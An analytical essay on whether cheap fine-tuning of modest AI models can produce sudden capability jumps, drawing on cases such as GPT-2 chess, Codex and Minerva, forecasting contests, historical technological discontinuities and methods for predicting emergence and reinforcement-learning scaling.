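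By 1995, other researchers had tried the same learning rule on chess and Go, with results that Tesauro called encouraging. The chess program, though, learned by playing against an existing program instead of itself. An Othello program that learned by self-play beat a fairly strong conventional one. So the method had some success in other games, but a forecaster would have needed to understand why it worked in backgammon to guess where it would work next.

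### Language models and chess

In late 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced that year, could learn chess. Millions of games are recorded as text, so a model trained to continue such a record would in effect be choosing a move. According to Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), the programmer Shawn Presser had a working version within a week.

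GPT-2 played chess badly. Alexander, who plays about once every two years, beat it, and a stronger player checkmated it in 29 moves. It did well in common openings and poorly outside them. In one game, Alexander's moves happened to resemble a standard opening, and GPT-2 gave the standard reply, which lost its queen in this position.

Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020), in *The Chess Transformer*, tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights on 2.8 million games. Each training run took 8 to 10 hours. About 10% of the model's moves were illegal, and the researchers used ordinary chess software to filter these out when people played against it. They did not measure its playing strength. When the model generated whole games, including the players' ratings, the higher-rated player won 70.9% of the time, so it had learned something about how ratings relate to results.

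Alexander came closest to a forecast when he argued in 2019 that GPT-2 was a general pattern-recogniser and could do unexpected things with any problem that someone could turn into text. He guessed well about the range of things GPT-2 could learn, but did not predict how skilled it would become. The chess case clearly involves a modest system and a cheap change, but it does not meet the condition on the size of the gain, since conventional chess programs were already far better than any human. In a later student project at Stanford, Jiang tuned the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 on chess tasks and found that it compared well with ChatGPT at choosing moves, which is a fairer test than measuring it against conventional chess programs.

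A much stronger result came in September 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model it had tuned to follow instructions. Users soon discovered that it played chess roughly like a skilled human, though no one outside OpenAI had tuned it for chess. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, told readers that they "should be very surprised", because until then only programs designed for chess had played it well.

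Players reported that the versions of GPT-3.5 tuned for conversation were far worse at chess. Conversational tuning may have damaged the skill or only made it harder to elicit, since chat models are tuned to reply to messages rather than continue a bare list of moves. Either way, anyone who tested only the chat versions would have badly underestimated the underlying model's ability. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chess skill was accidental.

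### Codex

GPT-3 could write very simple programs, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers tested how much better a model would do after training on a large amount of code. They trained GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 new programming problems they had written, and counted a solution as correct if it passed automatic checks.

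| Model | Weights | Solved at the first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 billion | 0 |
| Tabnine (a commercial code-completion tool) | Not stated | 2.6 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2 |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 |

A small model trained on code did better than a general one twenty times its size. GPT-J was not a code model, but it scored well above GPT-3 because about 8% of its training data was code from GitHub.

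Chen and colleagues improved Codex further with a little more tuning on problems closer to those in the test. They collected about 10,000 problems from programming contests and similar websites and 40,000 functions from public projects, removed any that Codex never solved in 100 attempts, and trained on the rest. This raised the largest model's score to 37.7%. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5%.

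Codex trained on 100 billion tokens, while the GPT-3 models had trained on about 300 billion, so the tuning took about a third as much computation as the original training of the same model. This was far more than the 1% typical of fine-tuning at the time. But tuning the 300-million-weight version took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is 0.06% of the computation used to train the full-sized GPT-3, so someone with a small budget could have built a model that wrote better code than GPT-3.

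Starting from GPT-3 made Codex train faster but, surprisingly, did not make it better. Chen and colleagues suspect that the code collection was large enough for a model to learn everything it needed from it. Codex is therefore good evidence that a new training target can bring a large gain, but much weaker evidence that GPT-3 had untapped programming ability.

No outsider could have forecast a score on HumanEval, because the test appeared in the same paper as the result. The researchers built a specialised model because they expected it to do well. Scores jumped between models that were not trained on code and models that were, but once the researchers had tuned the small versions, the large one's score was little surprise. A straight line through the scores of the 300-million-parameter and 2.5-billion-parameter versions, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts about 27% for the 12-billion-parameter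 version, close to the actual 28.8%.

### Minerva and the MATH forecasts

Minerva is the best-documented surprise because forecasters had been paid to predict the top score on MATH, a collection of competition problems. In August 2021 the record was 6.9%, held by a tuned GPT-2. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released the test, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind with $5,000 in prizes for each question. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, about 21% a year later, and just over 50% in 2025.

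*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, achieved by Google's Minerva, which was published that day. Wu (2022), one of the developers, noted in the forum post *Minerva* that forecasters had predicted such a score for 2025. If Google had published a day later, the June 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but the forecast for 2023 would still have been far too low.

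Google made Minerva by training PaLM, its largest language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Google also had Minerva answer each problem many times and scored the most common answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives scores for three model sizes, which make it possible to separate the causes of Minerva's gains.

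| Weights | PaLM (%) | Minerva, one answer (%) | Minerva, most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

For the largest model, tuning added 24.8 points and voting another 16.7, so tuning accounts for about 60% of the rise from 8.8% to 50.3%. Size alone did little, since the untuned 540-billion-weight PaLM beat the old record by less than two points, but after tuning, the largest model led the smallest by almost twenty points. The effect of size depends on whether the model has been tuned, so no single share of the gain can be assigned to it.

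The smallest version is the most relevant to modest systems. With one answer per problem, it scored 14.1%, already more than the forecast for that month. With voting, it beat the forecast for June 2023, so the forecasts would have been too low even if Google had never built the larger versions. Tuning this small version still took a fair amount of computation. It trained on 164 billion tokens of mathematical text and other data, about a fifth as many as PaLM's pre-training used. The largest version trained on only about 3% as many tokens as PaLM's pre-training used, but because of its size, this still took more than a quarter of the computation that had gone into GPT-3.

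Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were simply bad at this, and mostly rejected the idea. Hypermind's interface limited how uncertain a forecast could be, but Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt also paid the group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the limit. They placed 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years after it was actually reached.

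Steinhardt was also surprised in 2021, but in the other direction. He thought 50% by 2025 was too optimistic. The following year he registered his own predictions, as he explains in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

The contest included three other tests. Progress was also much faster than expected on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, where forecasters predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. It was somewhat faster than expected on recognising actions in videos, but slower than expected on recognising images altered to fool the system, where forecasters predicted 70.4%.

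### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks to humanity and progress in several technologies. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

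A 2.3% event should happen about once in 43 tries, so a single miss proves little. But both groups also gave low odds to the actual results on three other AI tests, including MATH and MMLU. Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The four mistakes are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all of them wrong. The miss on MATH is the hardest to excuse, because Minerva's result was public for most of the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

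The systems that reached gold were frontier models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, not modest ones, so this case serves only as a comparison. Tuning probably played a large part, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the easier AIME. But neither company has published what its base model would have scored on the Olympiad problems, and both systems also used a lot of computation on each problem, so any figure for tuning's share would be a guess.

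### When forecasters were right or expected too much

More recent forecasts have been more accurate, at least over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's predictions of the best results any AI system would reach on five tests by the end of 2025. All five tests measure frontier systems.

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
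|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast was less bold than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 24% when many people answered. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted higher scores than models achieved. Some reasoned that developers were working hard on this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI finds both arguments sensible and is unsure why scores did not go higher. Between them, the models had solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

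A shorter horizon probably helped these forecasters more than their background or their expectations about AI. Predicting a year ahead on a test with several earlier results is much easier than predicting three years ahead on a test that hardly anyone has tried. The forecasters may also have been unusually well placed, since most had experience in AI and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this soonest predicted the scores no better than the others.

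*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated gains on the same software test. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75%.

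Most other forecasts from the same period underestimated the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions, including some of Todd's own. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI passed that in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The largest error was about unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

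One survey's forecasts for the end of 2026 were nearly met before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The length of a task is the time it takes a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

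All these questions ask about the best score by any system, and modest systems now rarely get the top score. Forecasters' recent track record is therefore some evidence of their general habits, but it doesn't test whether they can predict what a small model will do after tuning.

### Hindsight

Once a result is known, it is easy to find reasons why people should have expected it. After the MATH result, a commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, because few models had been tried on the test and the record on LAMBADA, another language test, had once risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This is a good argument, and the commenter admitted to making it after the fact. But LAMBADA comes to mind because its scores jumped. Someone explaining the slow progress on altered images could have picked a test where scores had stayed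 flat.

Hindsight can also make a result seem more surprising than it was. About three years after TD-Gammon's success, Tesauro described it as unexpected, and anyone announcing a discovery has a reason to stress how unlikely it looked. Steinhardt believes the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted progress on MATH even less accurately than the forecasters did. He has some evidence, since at least one person told his group that the test was pointlessly hard, but he concedes that nobody had collected researchers' predictions in advance.

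### Failures nobody recorded

Four of the five cases are famous because they worked, and GPT-2's chess is famous because it was funny. Before chess, the writer Gwern Branwen had tuned GPT-2 on poetry and folk music, with some charming results. If he had failed on other subjects, the failures would probably have gone unreported, as most tuning failures do. Tesauro's only cited source for one early attempt to train a chess program with TD-Gammon's learning rule was private communication with the researcher. Without a list of attempts, nobody can tell how often they succeed.

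Another problem is that forecasters are usually asked about tests on which AI still does badly, and the record on a test can only rise. With the MATH record at 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most 5.8 points, but too low by as many as 87. Even unbiased forecasters would therefore make most of their very large errors by expecting too little. A fairer measure of surprise is how much probability they gave to what happened. MATH still counts as a surprise by that measure, because the result, 50.3%, was in the far tail of the forecasters' distribution.

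## How often should such jumps be expected?

The closest substitute for a list of tuning attempts is the history of other technologies. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched that history for sudden advances.

### The general record

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for steep graphs, and readers, whom AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for an example. For the cases they pursued, the researchers chose something measurable, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, collected historical figures for it, and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate any jump equaled.

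*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 case studies and lists ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend.

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure, from about 13 to 62.5 metres |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size, to about five times the weight of any earlier ship |
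| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message, which had taken over a week by ship |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same, eight years after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object, to about 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, to about four times that of the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of the longest bridge span |
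| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight, from about 2 to about 4,500 times that of TNT |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

At least one jump of this kind occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years. Large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of the total progress, so most progress was gradual even in trends that looked abrupt enough to investigate.

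These rates are too high for technology in general because the researchers went looking for jumps, so AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound. The only two AI trends studied, in chess programs and image recognition, contained no jump equal to ten or more years of progress, though the image recognition data covered just two years.

The record is also hard to apply to tuning. Most of the ten events were huge projects (the first nuclear weapons cost about $23 billion in 2018 money), whereas tuning is cheap by definition. Few AI results could qualify, because most AI tests have a maximum score.

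### A less selected list

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had contributed to AI Impacts' research, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He concluded that there had been a jump in 19 of them, possibly in another 13, and probably not in the other 18.

Sempere called 12 of the jumps on his list of 50 technologies big (24%). He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, clear jump, leaving 4 technologies in 50 (8%). For technologies that had a big jump, the average wait was 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. He rounded these results to a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, clear jump and, if it does, about a 1% chance in any one year. Multiplying the two gives a 0.1% chance per year.

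That is the same as AI Impacts' rate of one per thousand years, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Sempere mostly read each technology's Wikipedia article and used his judgement, and the factor of a third was a guess.

A member of AI Impacts also pointed out that some entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies, each of which had its own chance to jump. The rate for something narrow should therefore be lower, which matters here because a tuning target is usually very narrow. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries, and found big jumps in 24% of each. With only 50 entries, though, he could easily have missed a real difference.

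### If the change is so cheap, why has nobody made it?

Thousands of people tune AI models, so a sceptic would expect them to have found most of the changes that bring large gains for little effort, especially where those gains are worth money.

In September 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a much bigger version of this question. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected AI to become more useful fairly smoothly until it transformed the economy. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought its effects could go from modest to overwhelming with little warning. MIRI (2021) published the first part of their exchange that November. Both relied on general views about how often people overlook something important, though neither was thinking mainly of small tuned models.

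Christiano argued that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that more people work on something the more valuable it would be. If many people have already searched an area, the easy improvements are probably gone. He expected small ideas with large effects to be rare in an industry as big as machine learning, and said he would be surprised if a research project produced far more value than it cost. He would not be surprised by a tenfold return in a case chosen because it worked.

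Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but not that they always do. He thought that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough and that adding researchers beyond about 50 often doesn't help much, so a rich field may still search badly. He also doubted that large numbers of intelligent people reliably act on what they could know. He said that financial markets, where far more people are looking, had reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had read about weeks earlier.

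He also argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95% of the effect. For example, he said no earlier cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had attracted a tenth of its transactions. An AI project might likewise fail until somebody mentions one missing technique.

Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects, but not to the best systems, whose developers have already made the easy improvements. His view allows for a small model to improve enormously when someone applies a technique that leading developers already use. But it makes it unlikely that a small model will overtake the best systems with few resources at something many people care about.

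### What happened in Go

Yudkowsky and Christiano both discussed the board game Go, where DeepMind's programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017. These were leading systems, so the case is only a comparison for jumps from modest ones. Yudkowsky took it as evidence that progress can suddenly depart from its trend. Christiano first put the programs about five or six years ahead of the trend, then raised his estimate to about ten. He attributed the gap to how little earlier work had gone into Go, where progress had mostly come from individual programmers until a large laboratory joined in.

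Both readings are reasonable. If Christiano's explanation is right, jumps are likely wherever a capable team is the first to take a task seriously, as is the case with many tuning targets. But the explanation is easy to apply after the fact, because the field behind almost any success looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903, but many had worked on flight, if balloons count. Similarly, many people work on language models, but few work on using them to rank research ideas. To test the explanation fairly, someone would have to define the field and count the people in it before the jump.

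The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden result. By Grace's account, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then reflected sixteen years of improvement in speed all at once.

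Similarly, once a little tuning teaches a base model the required answer format, much of what it had already learned can show up in its score at once.

### Where few people have looked

The sceptical argument is weakest where a success would earn little money. Suppose that trying a target costs $10,000 and has a 0.5% chance of producing a jump. Getting one would take 200 attempts on average and cost $2 million. A company that cares only about profit would leave the target alone unless a jump were worth more than that to it. A jump that helps people with a rare disease, or speakers of a small language, might be worth much more than $2 million to them but not to any company.

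People can be put off even a valuable target if scoring a model is expensive. If each test requires $1 million worth of human participants, success would have to be worth $200 million to break even at the same odds. This example is invented, but it illustrates how a target can stay untried even when everyone involved behaves sensibly.

People also try things for reasons other than profit. GPT-2 learned chess because a blogger wondered whether it could. Curious people try some of the targets that companies neglect, but they choose them haphazardly and are unlikely to try them all.

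The sceptic's argument is also weaker when a method is new, because a target on which older methods failed is effectively untried again. The chemistry model ether0 appeared in 2025, the same year that DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 with automatic checks. Earlier failures to teach language models chemistry would have been weak evidence about whether the newer kind of training would work. As people apply a method to more targets, the sceptic's question becomes harder to answer. AI agents that tune models could speed this up by making each attempt cheaper.

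### Would a jump on a neglected task matter?

Christiano expected jumps in areas where few people work, but thought most would stop at a level that didn't matter much. AI Impacts makes a similar point in its essay on sudden progress in AI, using the example of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns. Their number might rise sharply if a rich person took an interest, but this would not be a technological advance. If people had cared about marshmallow unicorns, they would already have been making them, and the number would have risen more gradually.

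The historical cases give this some support. Of 16 trends in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, 11 had a jump of over a century. None of the six trends in how well a product did its main job had one. These figures include unclear jumps, and six trends is a small sample. Individual cases fit the pattern too. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and Germany used it mainly to frighten Parisians.

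AI Impacts also offers an economic reason. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times more to reach that speed. The first such gun would fire much faster bullets but also be very expensive, so its buyers would get little more for their money than before. Nuclear weapons may be an example, since they were vastly more powerful for their weight but not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. But this reasoning assumes that manufacturers know about the threshold and spend accordingly. If someone finds a large gain by accident and at little cost, there may be no extra expense to offset it.

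In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) collected the arguments about sudden progress for AI Impacts and found none of those for a jump very compelling. But many people who had thought about the subject disagreed, so Grace concluded that the collection was probably missing something.

Persuasion is a good test because a narrow gain there could matter by itself. Suppose a campaign uses the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which moved opinions about 3 points further than the untuned one, to talk to 500,000 of a country's 50 million voters. Average national opinion would move by an extra 0.03 points, far too little for a poll to detect, but the extra persuasion might decide a close vote if those voters lived in the right places. However, a shift in opinion doesn't always change how someone votes, and most people might refuse to talk to the chatbot.

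AI Impacts could fairly answer that campaigns already had other ways to persuade people, and that larger models were still more persuasive than the tuned one. The jump was therefore in how persuasive a small model could be, not in the best persuasion available. The argument from broad measures is a good reason to doubt that a neglected jump will transform an economy, but not to doubt that one could swing a close vote.

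### A thousand untried targets

Yudkowsky said that he could not have predicted in 2015 that Go was the field about to depart from its trend, and that to bet on surprises he would have to bet on a whole collection of trends. Predicting that something in a collection will jump is much easier than predicting which one, as an illustrative calculation shows.

Suppose there are 1,000 targets that nobody has tried, each with a 0.5% chance of producing a jump, and that the results are independent. The expected number of jumps is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. The chance of at least one is

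$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The number of jumps would be between two and nine about 93% of the time. Someone who predicted "no jump" for every target would be right about 995 times in 1,000 and surprised about five times. Forecasts for individual targets can therefore be good even when surprises are frequent overall.

The result depends heavily on the 0.5%, which is an assumption and not an estimate from any study:

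| Chance of a jump at each target | Expected jumps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99.3% |

There are good reasons to keep the figure low. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in the 2021 discussion how anyone could give a sudden leap in AI more than a 5% chance without doing the same for countless startups that promise to revolutionise their industries. Many of those promises sound plausible, but very few come true. A tuning jump is a much smaller event than the leap he had in mind, but most proposals for new targets probably also sound better than they turn out to be.

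The table can also allow for jumps that don't matter. If only one jump in ten makes a difference to anyone, the chance of an important jump falls from 0.5% to 0.05% per target. The expected number of important jumps is then 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 39%.

How often jumps happen also depends on how quickly people try the targets. If people tried 100 targets a year, and each had a 0.5% chance of producing a jump, they would get one jump every two years on average. If cheaper tuning let them try all 1,000 targets in a single year, they would expect five jumps that year, then none until someone thought of new targets or a new method.

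### When one method decides everything

The calculation assumes that success at one target is independent of success at another, which is unlikely if people use the same method on all of them. Suppose a new method has a 10% chance of being useful. If it is useful, each target has a 5% chance of a jump, and if it isn't, there are no jumps. The chance at each target is still 10% × 5% = 0.5%, and the expected number of jumps is still five. But now there is a 90% chance of no jumps and a 10% chance of about fifty.

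With several methods, each used on its own share of the targets, the answer falls in between:

| How the 1,000 targets depend on methods | Expected jumps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One method for all | 5 | 10% |
| 10 methods, 100 targets each | 5 | 65% |
| 50 methods, 20 targets each | 5 | 96% |
| Every target independent | 5 | 99.3% |

Real tuning probably lies somewhere in the middle. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and chemistry, which suggests that many targets share a method. But a method that works can give very different results from one model to another, as happened when Qwen and Llama were trained on research ideas.

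When targets share a method, the first jump also changes how many more to expect. In the single-method example, one jump proves that the method is good, which raises the chance of a jump at each remaining target from 0.5% to 5%. Someone who had correctly thought any jump unlikely should then expect dozens more.

High-temperature superconductors followed this pattern. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. This was only modestly above the trend, but the type of material was a surprise. Other researchers quickly tried related ceramics, and one of them passed 90 kelvin the next year, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

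Grace found similar clustering elsewhere. Progress changed pace sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and some of the jumps were unclear. If the pattern holds for tuning, jumps will tend to come in bursts after a new method appears, with long quiet periods between, so the average yearly rate will be a poor guide to how many jumps to expect in any particular year.

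## Can a jump be predicted before anyone makes it?

A poor average would matter less if people could predict individual jumps. Whether they can depends on what they want to predict. Researchers can now forecast fairly well how far training will go once a developer has picked a model, a task and a training method. A company about to release a model can test whether it hides a particular skill, though this takes some effort. But researchers have no method for predicting which task or type of training will bring the next surprise.

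### Using weak models to predict stronger ones

On some tests, language models score no better than chance until pre-training reaches a certain point, then start to improve. Researchers call this emergence. Before that point, forecasters have little evidence to use because every available model scores at about chance.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that tuning provides the missing information. A model tuned on the task starts to improve at an earlier stage of pre-training than an untuned one, and more tuning examples move the starting point earlier still. By tracking how the starting point moves back as the examples become fewer, they could estimate where it would be with no tuning at all. The procedure has four steps:

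1. Take copies of a small model that its developers saved during pre-training, and record each copy's pre-training loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text.
2. Tune each copy on all the examples for a task, and again on random subsets. The most useful subsets often have only a few hundred examples.
3. Fit one formula to all the scores.
4. Use the formula to find the starting point for an untuned model that sees only a few solved examples in its prompt.

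The formula is

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\; 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$L$ is the model's pre-training loss and $D$ is the number of tuning examples. $E(D)$ is the loss at which scores begin to rise, $B$ is the score above that loss, and $A$ sets how fast the score rises as the loss falls further. If $E(D)$ is 1.9, a model with a loss of 2.0 still scores $B$, and one with a loss of 1.8 scores $0.1A$ more. The fit also gives $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$.

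Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They fitted the formula to copies of the 3-billion-weight model, which scored close to chance, and checked the predictions against the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. All four predicted starting points were within 0.1 of the actual loss. A model whose loss is 0.1 lower gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average.

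They then left out the better copies to see how early the prediction would have worked. On MMLU, the first model to improve had needed 4.3 times as much computation as the best model used for the prediction. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. These ranges are short compared with what is possible once models have begun to improve at a task, when forecasting is much easier. OpenAI has predicted such scores from models that used about a thousandth of the computation.

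The GSM8K figure is also a little generous, because it counts the earliest successful prediction even though a later one, made with more data, narrowly failed. In all four cases the stronger models already existed, so the only real forecast was for APPS, a hard programming test that even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, almost always failed. Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 would start to improve at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this unless Meta trains such a model on the same data.

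Chance may limit how well anyone can predict a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a 2026 paper, reports that how soon a model acquires a skill depends heavily on its random starting weights. Larger models acquire skills earlier and more often, but two models that differ only in their starting weights can acquire the same skill at different times.

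The method also predicts in the wrong direction for someone worried about modest systems, because it uses tuned small models to predict untuned large ones. It would be more useful to know how many examples would make a particular small model start to improve. The formula implies an answer, the value of $D$ at which $E(D)$ equals the model's own loss, but Snell and colleagues tested only the other direction.

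### Extending the curve of a training run

Reinforcement learning takes many steps, so a developer can measure progress early in a run and extend the curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the share of correct answers after an amount $C$ of computation, $R_0$ the share at the start and $A$ the ceiling. $C_{mid}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 2,000 processor-hours, with $B$ equal to 2. It would score 28% after 1,000 hours, 40% after 2,000, 52% after 4,000 and about 58% after 8,000.

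In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours, excluding the unsteady beginning, and extended it to 100,000. The model's later scores followed it closely. A larger model followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 hours. When the researchers repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points either way.

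These are good forecasts, but they cover the second half of a run whose first half somebody has already paid for. They also assume that the method stays the same. In one experiment, the program that wrote the answers and the program that updated the weights rounded their numbers slightly differently, so they disagreed about how likely each token was. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A forecaster who had fitted the old curve perfectly would have missed those nine points. (With the researchers' final combination of methods, the same fix made little difference to this model.)

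Early results can also mislead anyone comparing two methods. Training with fewer problems per step looked better at first but levelled off at a lower score, while longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Fitting a curve to each method's scores helps by estimating its ceiling, which may be higher for the method that scores lower early on.

### What the 2026 studies add

Khatri and colleagues measured progress on held-out problems from the same collection they trained on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested other subjects. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, and then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much computation in total. The forecasts were accurate for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning.

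Over the first 200 steps, a straight line, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, often fitted the data almost as well as the S-curve. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming flattened out as the S-curve predicted. The early data therefore did not show which curve each model would follow. Side effects were even harder to predict. The same mathematics training moved Qwen's and Google's Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many tests from other subjects.

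Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tried to predict the result from the state of the model before reinforcement learning. They pre-trained small models on records of human chess games, tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, they found that

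$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{ref})$$

Here $f(L)$ is the score at a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, $C_{ref}$, and depends only on the pre-training loss $L$. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds $g$ points, and $g$ is larger for models with more weights ($N$) and especially more pre-training tokens ($T$). The correlation between loss and final score had an absolute value between 0.93 and 0.99. Loss was less closely correlated with scores before reinforcement learning, so comparing loss may show a difference between two models that isn't visible in their starting scores. A language model with a billion weights showed the same pattern in mathematics.

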